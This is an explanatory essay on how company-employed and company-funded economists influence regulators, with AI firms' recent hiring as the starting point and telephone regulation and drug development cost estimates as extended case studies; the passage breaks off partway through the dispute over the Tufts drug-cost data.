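# How In-House Economic Research Shapes the Regulation of Frontier AI Firms

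## How company economists reach regulators

Regulated companies have long employed economists, paid academics for economic work, and supplied much of the data that officials use. Telephone companies did this, drug makers and ride-hailing firms do it, and companies that build advanced AI have now started. Between May and July 2026, Google hired the economist Alexander Imas from the University of Chicago, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. All three study how AI will affect jobs. According to the Washington Post story *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), they will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business.

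An in-house economist works for the company whose products or conduct they study. A firm-funded economist works elsewhere, usually at a university, and takes fees, grants or data from a company with a stake in the findings. People move between these positions fairly easily. Imas, Jones and Korinek, for example, are all on leave from their universities and can go back. A company can also use both kinds of economist at once. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes its economics team's work as publishing and funding research to help policymakers and the public. In June 2026 the company committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic impact. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the money would go to trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising. This funding ties researchers to the company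 less closely than a salary would, but the company still picks the policies. Under arm's-length funding, by contrast, a separate body hands out the company's money, chooses the projects and controls publication.

Economists in both positions have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or ideological stake in the result. Having one does not imply misconduct or prove sponsorship bias, which is a systematic tendency of funded studies to favor the funder. Researchers have to measure that tendency across many studies before they can assert it.

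Regulators read this work because they often have nothing else. A telephone company knows what it costs to run a line to a farmhouse, but the commission that sets its rates does not. Similarly, a frontier AI firm (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) has records of how customers use its products, which outsiders usually cannot get. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organization on AI and work, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on AI's effect on jobs. A company that publishes good data therefore helps the government, and its economists may well be better informed than anyone else involved. But the government can rarely tell how good the data are without asking the company.

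### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The idea goes back to George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit." He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Cash is often the least useful because it attracts new firms that then share the subsidy, while control over entry keeps them out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since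 its creation in 1938.

Stigler argued that voters tolerate policies like oil import quotas because following them takes time and effort. By his estimate, the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and he thought an informed public vote would have rejected them. But the public can't vote on every quota, so citizens leave these decisions to representatives, and the industry has far more reason than any one driver to follow what the representatives do.

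Stigler's statistical test used the limits that every state placed on truck size and weight in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened railroads less) and where roads were better. Those variables accounted for about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is weaker evidence than the paper's fame suggests. An honest highway department would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the road variable does not distinguish capture from prudence. Fifty years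 later, an otherwise admiring critic in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, listed overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses.

In Stigler's account, industry offers politicians votes and money, and economic research has little role. Later writers explained how research could matter. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Luigi Zingales (2014) set bribery aside and described three legal influences on regulators: the hope of a future job, the need for information, and the habits of thought that come from specialized training and a small circle of colleagues. Unless a law compels disclosure, an agency has to bargain for the information it needs, and both sides know that the other could stop cooperating. An official in doubt also has reason to favor the company, because it will publicize a ruling that wrongly hurts it, while one that wrongly helps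 it tends to go unnoticed.

Zingales also argued that the same forces act on economists. Academics who need confidential company data must build a reputation for treating their sources kindly, and economists whose views suit business get consulting work more easily. He acknowledged that this capture is far from complete and that economists who rely on public data are less exposed to it.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak argues that regulators accept economic arguments partly because of who makes them. They tend to trust people they see as their own kind, people of higher status and people they know socially. In 1992 Barbara Smiley of California sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest," which meant that only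 the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like plain capture, but there was a respectable economic argument for the rule: a bank that cannot charge late payers will raise interest rates for everybody. An official who sees herself as a sophisticated steward of efficient markets will find that argument more congenial than one who sees herself as a defender of the little guy, even if both want ordinary customers to be better off.

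The evidence for what Kwak called cultural capture, in which status and relationships influence regulators, is indirect. Kwak relied on laboratory experiments, such as one in which people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz. That setting is very different from a banking agency. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that good data on the social ones are hard to find. The idea is still useful here because economics is a kind of expertise that carries status. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, for example, advertises a forum in Washington that brings policymakers together with industry leaders. The event may be informative and proper, but it also builds the relationships Kwak had in mind.

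### Five channels of influence

Capture is the possible result. The means are more ordinary, and a company can use several of them on the same decision.

A company can give officials a theory of how its market works, which they can use to decide which facts matter. The Bell System dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century. According to the historian Richard R. John, in an article in ProMarket's *Academic Capture*, it paid for history books and research centers to persuade the public that its success came from technology and economic incentives and owed little to favorable regulation.

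Company research can also supply a key number. Numbers spread more easily than theories because a legislator can repeat one without having read the study behind it. *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, Chicago Booth's shorter version of Zingales's essay, gives the example of a paper that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies, commissioned from well-known economists. The economists put the chance of a shock as bad as the one assumed in the companies' capital rules at well under one in 500,000, but the government had to rescue both companies in 2008.

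A company can influence regulators more subtly by controlling the data, without saying anything false, or anything at all. It decides which records exist, who can see them and in what form, and therefore which questions anyone can answer. Tiku reported that when policymakers at an AI summit in India in February 2026 approached Pamela Mishkin, who for a time led economic research at OpenAI, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT would give them only partial information.

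A company can also supply an expert who testifies, sits on panels or takes calls from congressional offices. Zingales observed that defendants usually have more to lose in a lawsuit than plaintiffs' lawyers can afford to spend, so economists earn more by becoming known for defending powerful companies than for testifying against them.

Finally, the company can practice selective publication, releasing favorable findings and withholding or delaying the others. It often does this through a right of review, a contractual power to see, change, delay or block a paper before it comes out. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of several AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He would not name the firms, so his account can't be checked.

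Zingales compared the effect to a coin toss that researchers may report only when it lands tails. Readers could work out the number of heads if they knew the total number of tosses, but they almost never know the total for company research. The company doesn't have to forbid much, because researchers who expect bad results to go unpublished will stop looking where bad results are likely. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Economists may differ, since AI companies seem to hire them to publish. By October 2026, Jones and Korinek had co-written *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey study that Anthropic released.

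### Where economic evidence enters a decision

Legislation is the least formal point of entry. No rule governs what legislators must read, and whoever has the facts when the drafting starts has an advantage. In 1933 and 1934 the Roosevelt administration needed a great deal of information quickly to draft federal securities laws, and the established investment banks offered to provide it. Zingales writes that they gained some influence over the legislation in return, and that the Senate's Pecora investigation of Wall Street left them largely alone.

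After a law passes, agencies fill in the details, and since 1981 presidents have required US agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules. Companies bear the cost of compliance, so they are the natural source for that estimate and have a reason to make it high. Agencies must also consider public comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose work Kwak discusses, argued that interest groups exploit this duty by burying officials in complex material, and called the result "information capture." But the number of comments alone does not decide the outcome. When the Comptroller's office proposed in 2003 to shield national banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters. The great majority of the letters that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

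Price setting depends even more on the company's own records. A commission that sets telephone rates has to decide what the service costs to provide and what return investors should earn, and it starts both calculations from figures the company compiled. Similarly, when a manufacturer has run the trials of its own medicine, a public health system relies on the manufacturer's data to decide whether the medicine is worth its price.

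Merger reviewers must predict whether the combined company would raise prices or save enough money to lower them. Their evidence is largely the merging companies' sales records and plans, which the companies' economists have usually worked on for months before the filing. US agencies normally have an initial thirty days to decide whether to look more closely.

In court, by contrast, each side hires its own economist and can challenge the other's, which is a safeguard if both sides can pay. This safeguard has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the rule that had decided Smiley's case, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

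### Frontier AI regulation in December 2026

Congress has several AI bills before it but has passed none. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three serious proposals of early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act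 would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Hashim (2026) judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. In Washington, the companies have accepted only voluntary commitments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes a safety accord covering independent audits that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29. In December six of the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026) reported January dates for control standards and board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The European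 Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding and has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025. Those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

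## Telephone regulation: economists paid by the Bell System and its rivals

Around 1970, AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, had two reasons to want its own economists. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interstate telephone service, had begun to let newcomers such as MCI sell long-distance links, and academic economists were arguing that the usual method of regulation made telephone companies wasteful. Regulators set rates so that a company earned a fixed percentage on the capital it had invested. If they allowed 10 percent and capital cost the company only 8, every extra $100 of equipment earned it $2 a year in profit, even where a cheaper method would have needed less equipment. Economists call this incentive to overinvest the Averch-Johnson effect.

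### Economics at Bell Laboratories

Elizabeth Bailey was a computer programmer at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, when its managers asked employees with economics degrees to spend a summer looking into regulation. She volunteered and studied the distortions that rate-of-return regulation causes. She later told the story to Robert Willig, who had worked under her, in *Interview of Elizabeth Bailey* (Willig, 2010). She recalled that the managers did not find it easy to have a programmer theorizing in public about inefficiency at firms like AT&T. But all three members of the company's council of economic advisers, William Baumol, Alfred Kahn and Otto Eckstein, endorsed her work. The company then encouraged her to take a doctorate at Princeton, where Baumol headed the program and admitted her.

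She returned and helped build an economics group. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Elizabeth Ellery Bailey*, she supervised economic analysis at the laboratories from 1973 and headed the economics research department from 1975 to 1977. Her colleagues included Willig, John Panzar, Martin Perry and Gerald Faulhaber, all of whom went on to academic careers. They studied the economics of a monopoly that sells many products from one network, much as their employer did.

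AT&T deserves credit for promoting someone whose first finding was that companies like it waste money. But that person traced the waste to the regulators' formula, a conclusion a company can easily accept.

AT&T also started a journal, the *Bell Journal of Economics and Management Science*, in 1970. The College of the Holy Cross's library record *Bell journal of economics* lists AT&T as the publisher. The journal became the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1984 and is still a leading journal in the field. It was a serious publication from the start. Its most cited article, according to the citation index CitEc, is Robert Merton's 1973 paper on option pricing. The second is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, the founding text of capture theory, so AT&T paid to publish the argument that industries acquire their own regulators.

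The company's own economists and advisers appeared there too. According to EconPapers, an index of economics articles, the second issue included a survey of rate-of-return regulation by Baumol and Alvin Klevorick, and the first issue of 1977 opened with Panzar and Willig's *Free Entry and the Sustainability of Natural Monopoly*. Later that year the journal ran a book review by William Baxter, who broke up AT&T five years later as the government's chief antitrust lawyer. The journal would have been of little use to AT&T, or anyone else, if it had printed only friendly work. Because it also printed Merton and Stigler, it gave the company's economists a respectable place to publish, and their papers could then be presented at hearings as peer-reviewed economics.

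### Sustainability

The Bell Laboratories group showed that a firm with a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, can still be vulnerable to rivals. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, gave a short proof for a growing market.

Suppose a plant for 100 customers costs 150 to build today, and a plant for 50 more customers who arrive later will cost 60. Serving everybody this way costs 210. A single plant for all 150, built today, would cost 215 because much of it would stand idle for years, so the firm is right to wait. Over the two periods, the firm cannot collect more than 150 from its original 100 customers, or a rival could build the first plant and undercut it. The other 60 must therefore come from the 50 late arrivals, at 1.20 each. Everyone in the second period pays the same price, so the original customers also pay 1.20 then. But a newcomer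 can then build one plant for all 150 customers at a cost of 135, or 0.90 each, and take the whole market. Society pays for a second plant it did not need, and the efficient firm loses its business.

A regulator who accepted this would have grounds to keep MCI out, and William Shepherd, an economist at the University of Michigan, thought that was the work's main practical effect. His *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector* called the sustainability papers a seemingly powerful rationale for preventing competition and listed the assumptions behind them. The largest is that the incumbent never responds to a new entrant. In the example above, the incumbent keeps its price at 1.20 while the newcomer builds a plant for 150, although the incumbent's plant is already paid for and it could cut the price to almost nothing. Shepherd also complained that the group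 treated sustainability as a yes-or-no matter, when a rival might take one product out of twenty and force the monopolist to adjust a few prices without ruining it.

Shepherd's own work may have influenced his view, since he had advised the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and had often testified in regulatory cases. But the merit of his objection about the passive incumbent doesn't depend on his background, and AT&T's behavior supported it. He reported that Bell officials dropped their resistance to competition in 1979 and 1980, apparently because they knew the company was stronger than the model implied.

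### Contestable markets

Baumol gave his paper as the presidential address to the American Economic Association on December 29, 1981. It was mainly about a theory that he, Panzar and Willig had developed further in a book. Baumol argued that a single seller can be enough for competition if others could enter the market, whereas ordinary textbooks hold that competition needs many sellers.

A perfectly contestable market is one where entry is completely free and exit costs nothing. Free entry here means that a newcomer has no disadvantage in technology or in the quality customers perceive, and that it can judge whether to enter by looking at the incumbent's current prices, before the incumbent reacts. Costless exit means that the newcomer can leave and get back everything it spent, apart from normal wear, so it has no sunk (unrecoverable) costs.

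Suppose a monopolist can supply a call for 7 and charges 10. A newcomer buys the same equipment, charges 9.90, takes all the customers and earns 2.90 on each call. When the monopolist cuts its price, the newcomer sells the equipment and keeps the profit. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist can prevent it only by charging 7. The same reasoning rules out waste, because a newcomer that spends 7 on a call can undercut a firm that spends 8. With two or more sellers, each price must also equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

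Baumol argued that if entry is that easy, a concentrated industry that nobody has entered for years may be showing "signs of virtue, not of vice," and that using antitrust law to break it up would do harm. He also said that regulators should presume against any legal barrier to entry. That presumption suited a large firm that wanted to be free of its regulator, but not a traditional telephone monopoly.

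He told his audience that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable and that the concept is mainly a benchmark. In the printed acknowledgments, he thanked the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation for supporting the research but did not mention AT&T, which he had advised.

Shepherd replied that the benchmark has very little to do with telephones. His fullest statement is in Shepherd and Graniere (1990), *Dominance, Non-Dominance, and Contestability in a Telecommunications Market*, a report for the research institute of the state utility commissions. He called three of the theory's assumptions heroic: that an entrant can replace the incumbent at once, that the incumbent does not react in time, and that the entrant has no sunk costs. A long-distance company has sunk costs because it must lay cable that has no other use and spend years persuading customers that it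 will stay in business. MCI spent more cash than it took in during each year from 1986 to 1988. AT&T's network connected to local networks at over 650 points, while MCI and Sprint had about 475 such points combined.

His other objection is harder to answer, and he thought it more serious because better data could not fix the flaw. It concerns two assumptions, that an entrant can replace a monopolist and that the incumbent will not notice the entrant. But a monopolist will notice any entrant large enough to replace it. The two assumptions are compatible only where every firm is small, and competition already works there.

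Baumol and Willig (1986) narrowed the claim in their reply, *Contestability*. They wrote that the theory had justified deregulation or immunity from antitrust law only in some special situations, and that elsewhere it had given regulators tools for controlling market power. They denied having meant to support people who think nearly all regulation is pointless. They also reported that agencies and courts had already adopted policies derived explicitly from the theory. Shepherd objected to this use of the theory. He said that the group claimed only to offer insights in academic debate, but that Baumol and Willig testified in major cases as if the result about monopolists were established. Shepherd (1995) repeated the charge in *Contestability vs. Competition*.

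Laboratory evidence gave the skeptics some support. In *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984) had people play the sellers in a market with natural-monopoly costs, where entrants bore a sunk cost that was neither zero nor prohibitive. Prices followed widely varying paths, which weakened support for the strong form of the theory. The theory may therefore hold when sunk costs are zero but fail when they are modest, which matters to a regulator who can't measure them precisely.

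### The 1982 settlement and the airline regulator

The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974 to break it up. Noam (1993) writes in *Assessing the Impacts of Divestiture and Deregulation in Telecommunications* that the company defended itself with a body of theory associated with Bell Laboratories and Princeton. On January 8, 1982, ten days after Baumol's address, the parties announced a settlement under which AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. According to American Heritage, the 22 companies had about $115 billion in assets, or three-quarters of the Bell System. They became seven regional companies in 1984.

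The economic research did not save the Bell monopoly, and several warnings about the breakup proved wrong. Noam notes that people often predicted local rates would rise by 300 percent. They rose by about 54 percent, from $11.58 to $17.78 a month, while interstate long-distance prices fell by a third. The share of households with a telephone rose from 91.4 percent in 1983 to 93.6 percent in 1991, and productivity growth at the Bell companies hardly changed. Poorer households lost a little, about $16 a year for the bottom fifth by one estimate. Noam warns that some of the data may be self-serving and that other factors also affected these outcomes.

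In return, the settlement let AT&T enter new markets. AT&T kept using the theory of contestable markets after its monopoly ended. From 1987 its officials argued that competition in long distance was already strong enough for complete deregulation, and its experts called the market contestable. In 1989 the Commission replaced its limit on AT&T's profits with a cap on the company's prices. Shepherd thought this premature. His co-author Robert Graniere, the institute's own economist, was much friendlier to the theory and did not think AT&T still dominated the market, but both thought the market was not contestable at the time. AT&T's share fell over several years, from 84 percent in 1984 to 63 percent in 1990 by Noam's figures, whereas hit-and-run entry would have wiped out that share within months or eliminated AT&T's profits.

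The ideas had wider influence than the company's case because the economists who held them changed jobs. Bailey left Bell Laboratories in 1977 for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes. Its chairman was Kahn, who had supported her when he was on AT&T's council and had then chaired New York's utility commission, as the Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917–2010* recounts. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978. Kahn moved to another post soon afterward, leaving Bailey as the only economist on the board while it rewrote the remaining rules.

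Contestability theory probably did not prompt airline deregulation, since Baumol's address came three years after the law, although the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes the theory as a rationale for removing government controls. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* credits older and simpler evidence. In 1974, a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which federal regulators did not control, cost $18.75, while a slightly longer regulated flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. Senate hearings in 1975 considered possible explanations, such as weather and traffic, and found that fuller planes with more seats explained the gap.

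Theory helped explain why airlines are unlike railroads. Bailey argued that the sunk costs of flying are in airports and air traffic control, which governments own, so an airline can move its planes to another route. Fares in 2005 were about 30 percent below what the old formula would have set, according to a study she cites. Shepherd pointed out that airlines with a large share of a route still charged more, so even this favorable case was only partly contestable. AT&T had no stake in air fares, and nothing suggests that Bailey was serving it. Her move shows that a company's research can affect policy beyond its own industry once its economists hold public office, regardless of what the company wanted from it.

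Willig also went into government, as chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1989 to 1991, according to his statement in a submission by the Australian pipeline operator APA (2024) to its regulator. By then contestability was a standard defense. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called it one of the favorite arguments of incumbent monopolists in antitrust cases.

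### The Baumol-Willig rule

After the breakup, any company that wanted to compete in telephone service needed to connect to the incumbent's local network, because its customers' calls usually had to end on lines the incumbent owned. The incumbent was therefore both its supplier and its competitor, and could drive it out of business by charging too much for the connection. Baumol and Willig proposed the efficient component pricing rule, under which the incumbent may charge its cost of providing access plus the profit it forgoes when the rival takes the customer.

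Suppose that the retail price of a service is 10. Giving access costs the incumbent 2, and the remaining stage, such as carrying the call and billing for it, costs it 5. Its total cost is 7 and its margin is 3. When a rival takes a customer, the incumbent bears the access cost of 2 and loses the margin of 3, so the charge is 5. There is a shorter way to the same number:

charge = access cost + (retail price − access cost − own cost of the remaining stage) = retail price − own cost of the remaining stage

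Here the access charge is 10 − 5 = 5. A rival that can do the remaining stage for 4 pays 5 for access, has total costs of 9, and can enter at a price below 10. A rival that needs 6 has total costs of 11 and stays out. The cost of access cancels out of the formula, so a rival can enter only if it does the remaining stage for less than the incumbent's 5. The rule is attractive because the firm with the lowest cost for that stage does the work. The incumbent earns 3 whether it serves the customer itself or sells access to the rival (5 − 2), so it has no reason to obstruct the rival.

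The incumbent's profit of 3 is also a difficulty. Critics asked what happens if the rival pays only the direct cost of access, which is 2. The rival that needs 6 for the rest of the service then has total costs of 8 and can charge that price. The incumbent, whose costs are 7, can match it and keep the customer. The less efficient rival may never serve anybody, but the price still falls from 10 to about 8, whereas under the rule the rival stays out and the price stays at 10.

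Whether this is a good outcome depends on what the margin of 3 pays for. A telephone company has large costs that no single call causes, and regulators often make it serve remote homes at a loss. If the margin covers those costs, a charge of 2 leaves them unpaid, and rivals will take the profitable customers. If the margin is monopoly profit, the rule permanently protects that profit from all competitors. In a contestable market the retail price would already be 7, the margin would be zero and the charge would be 2, so both sides would agree on the charge. The rule is harmless if the monopoly profit has already been eliminated, but the information needed to determine what the margin pays for is in the incumbent's accounts.

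### The rule in New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand was the first country to try the Baumol-Willig rule. In 1990 the government had sold its telephone company, Telecom, to Ameritech and Bell Atlantic, two of the seven regional companies from the Bell breakup. A new company, Clear Communications, in which MCI held a stake, wanted to offer local service to businesses and needed to connect to Telecom's network. New Zealand had no telephone regulator to set the charge, so Clear sued under general competition law. Telecom relied on the rule. The High Court accepted it, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because it could preserve monopoly profits. In October 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, sided with Telecom.

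The Privy Council's reasoning came almost directly from the theory. The law forbade a dominant company to use its dominance to keep others out. The judges held that a company does not do this if it acts as a firm without dominance would, and that a firm in a competitive market would also refuse to give up its profit without compensation. They accepted that the charge might include monopoly profit, but thought the government could deal with this through its separate power to control prices. The government had chosen not to use that power on Telecom's business rates.

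In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition and required the local companies to lease parts of their networks at prices based on cost. The Commission had to decide how to set those prices, and in August 1996 it rejected the Baumol-Willig rule, mainly because the rule starts from existing retail prices, which were not based on cost, and has no means of moving them toward competitive levels. The Commission instead based the charge on forward-looking cost, which is what the piece of network would cost if the company built it today with the most efficient technology, plus a reasonable share of common costs. In the example, that gives a charge near 2, or less if equipment has become cheaper. The local companies protested that they would never recover what they had actually spent, but the Supreme Court upheld the standard in 2002.

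By this time AT&T was on the other side. It had no local network and wanted to lease one cheaply, so it supported forward-looking cost. A footnote in *Rejoinder*, a contribution to a debate about telecommunications pricing, cites an affidavit that Baumol, Willig and Janusz Ordover filed for AT&T in the Commission's proceeding in July 1996. Baumol and Willig, whose rule had won for the incumbent in New Zealand, were now supporting the challenger in Washington. These positions can be consistent, because the rule assumes a sound retail price, and an economist can defend it in theory and oppose it where prices are far from cost. But business prices in New Zealand were unregulated, so the same reservation applied there.

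The two rulings are weaker evidence about persuasion than they seem. The judges had to decide whether Telecom had broken a general law, and they could leave the question of monopoly profit to others. The Commission had a statute that required cost-based prices and staff who could calculate them. It also heard well-funded economists on both sides, since AT&T and MCI were as rich as the companies they wanted to lease from.

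### Rival cost models

Forward-looking cost is the cost of a network that nobody has built, so someone has to simulate it. The Commission also needed a cost for every area to decide how much subsidy expensive rural lines should get. In 1995 MCI, Sprint and two of the regional companies, NYNEX and US West, had jointly sponsored one model, but their interests diverged after the 1996 law. AT&T and MCI sponsored the Hatfield model, built by a consulting firm of that name, while US West, Sprint and other companies with local networks sponsored the Benchmark Cost Proxy Model, or BCPM.

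Both models worked in roughly the same way. They placed customers on a map, grouped them into areas, laid imaginary cable from each area to the existing switching office, priced the equipment and turned the total into a monthly cost per line. They differed in their inputs. A modeler has to decide how much spare capacity to leave in each cable, how often telephone companies share poles and trenches with electric companies, how fast equipment wears out and what return investors require. Each choice is defensible within a range, but moving all of them toward one end changes the answer a great deal, so neither side had to falsify anything to reach its result. The Hatfield model produced low costs, which meant cheap leases and small subsidies, and AT&T and MCI would have paid for both. The BCPM produced higher costs.

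In May 1997 the Commission published ten criteria that a model had to meet. Several concerned engineering, such as using the most efficient technology reasonably available and keeping switching offices where they were. The criteria on openness were more unusual, and they meant that a sponsor could no longer submit a number without showing how it was calculated. The model and all its underlying data, formulas, computations and software had to be available for everyone involved to review, and the data had to be verifiable. Users also had to be able to change the critical assumptions, including the cost of capital and the sharing of poles, and see the effect on the result.

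Neither model satisfied the Commission, so its staff wrote their own, with help from William Sharkey, who had worked on the theory of natural monopoly at Bell Laboratories. In October 1998 the Commission adopted a model that combined the staff's method for locating customers and designing local lines with Hatfield's treatment of switching and the links between offices. It settled the inputs a year later, after another round of comments in which each side attacked the other's figures. The sponsors gave the Commission much of what it started with, and its own modelers spared it from having to choose between two answers from interested parties or split the difference.

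The Commission also gave up some accuracy for openness. The Hatfield sponsors had located many customers using a commercial database of real addresses, which is more accurate than guessing. But the other parties could not freely inspect that database, so the Commission did not use it. Its model instead spread customers evenly along the roads in each area, a cruder method that anyone could check.

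## Drug prices: the estimated cost of developing a new medicine

The Federal Communications Commission could insist on a cost model that anyone could check, because it set the prices and could reject a sponsor's figure. American arguments about drug prices have relied for decades on an estimate of the average cost of bringing one new medicine to market, which outsiders cannot recompute. The usual figure, $2.6 billion, comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD), a university research center in Boston that drug companies help fund. Companies often justify their prices by the cost of innovation, including failures, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive.

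### The Tufts estimates

The economist Joseph DiMasi has led the center's work on the question since the first of its three main studies. In *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues (1991) surveyed 12 American firms about 93 drugs. They estimated that each approved drug cost $114 million in cash, or $231 million including the cost of capital, in 1987 dollars. The second study, in 2003, used 68 drugs from 10 firms and produced an estimate of $802 million in 2000 dollars. In the third, *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used 106 drugs from 10 firms and estimated $2,558 million in 2013 dollars, 145 percent more than the 2003 estimate after inflation. They attributed most of the increase to more expensive trials and to a fall in the share of drugs that win approval after entering human testing, from 21.5 to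 11.8 percent.

Private grants cover about 55 percent of the center's operating expenses, according to Tufts CSDD's *Primary Research Platforms and Working Groups Overview*, and public money covers the rest. Tufts CSDD's *Financial Disclosure* lists drug companies, trade associations, government agencies and foundations among the funders. Sponsors may suggest topics, but the director and faculty choose what to study. The 2016 paper had no outside funding of its own, and no company commissioned the estimate. DiMasi is still a firm-funded economist, since companies pay part of his center's costs and supplied the data.

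The firms filled in a confidential survey, and the authors may not share the figures for individual companies and drugs. Readers see averages for each stage of testing, but not which firms answered or what any one drug cost.

### How the calculation works

Many candidate medicines fail, so the cost of developing a successful one has to include the cost of the failures. Suppose a company spends an average of $100 million on each candidate that enters human trials, and 12 percent of those candidates win approval. A hundred candidates then cost $10 billion and yield 12 medicines, at about $833 million each.

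The company also spends this money years before the medicine earns anything. Its investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime, and economists count that lost return, the cost of capital, as a cost of the project. The Tufts authors used 10.5 percent a year after inflation. If the company spent the whole $833 million seven years before approval, the cost at approval is $833 million × 1.105⁷, or about $1.68 billion. In general:

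cost per approved drug = (spending per candidate ÷ chance of success) × (1 + cost of capital)^years

At 7 percent a year, the estimated cost of the same medicine is about $1.34 billion, although the company's actual spending is unchanged. Raising the chance of success from 12 to 15 percent while keeping the rate at 10.5 percent also gives about $1.34 billion. Both inputs are estimated averages, and small disagreements about them affect the result as much as large disagreements about what trials cost.

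The actual calculation does this stage by stage. Human testing has three phases, each usually larger than the one before. DiMasi and colleagues put the average cost at $25.3 million for phase I, $58.6 million for phase II and $255.4 million for phase III. Of the candidates that enter trials, 59.5 percent reach phase II and 21.1 percent reach phase III, so the expected spending on each is 25.3 + 34.9 + 54.0, or $114.2 million. Dividing by the 11.83 percent chance of success gives $965 million per approved drug.

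Companies often cannot assign the cost of discovery and animal testing, which come before the trials, to particular drugs. The study therefore used the firms' total budgets, which suggested that this early work takes 30.8 percent of research spending. That adds $430 million and brings the cash cost to $1,395 million. The cost of capital then raises the early work from $430 million to $1,098 million, because that money is spent earliest, and the trials from $965 million to $1,460 million. The total is $2,558 million, or $2,082 million if the cost of capital is 7 percent.

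So 45 percent of the headline figure is the cost of capital, which no company paid to anybody. The campaign group Public Citizen emphasizes this, and some critics reject the cost of capital altogether, arguing that a drug company must do research to stay in business. The Tufts researchers reply that research is an investment like any other and that anyone who dislikes the adjustment can use the cash figure. They are right about the economics, because a firm that ignored the cost of capital would back projects that lose its shareholders money. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a 2021 review, found that the adjustment made up 33 to 51 percent of the total in four studies. But the number can mislead when others repeat it without explanation. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *The High Cost of Inventing New Drugs and of Not Inventing Them*, for example, describes $2.6 billion simply as the total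 cost to develop a drug and get it approved, which most readers would take to mean money spent.

### The dispute over the data

Light and Warburton (2005), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, criticized the 2003 study mainly because nobody could verify it. Of the 24 firms invited, 12 agreed to take part and 10 supplied usable data. Light and Warburton pointed out that these firms probably knew how the industry would use the result, benefited from a high figure and could have overstated their costs without anyone noticing. Firms with unusually high costs may also have been the most eager to take part. The study covered only new compounds that a company had developed itself, which Light and Warburton estimated at about 22 percent of new drug approvals and considered the most expensive kind.

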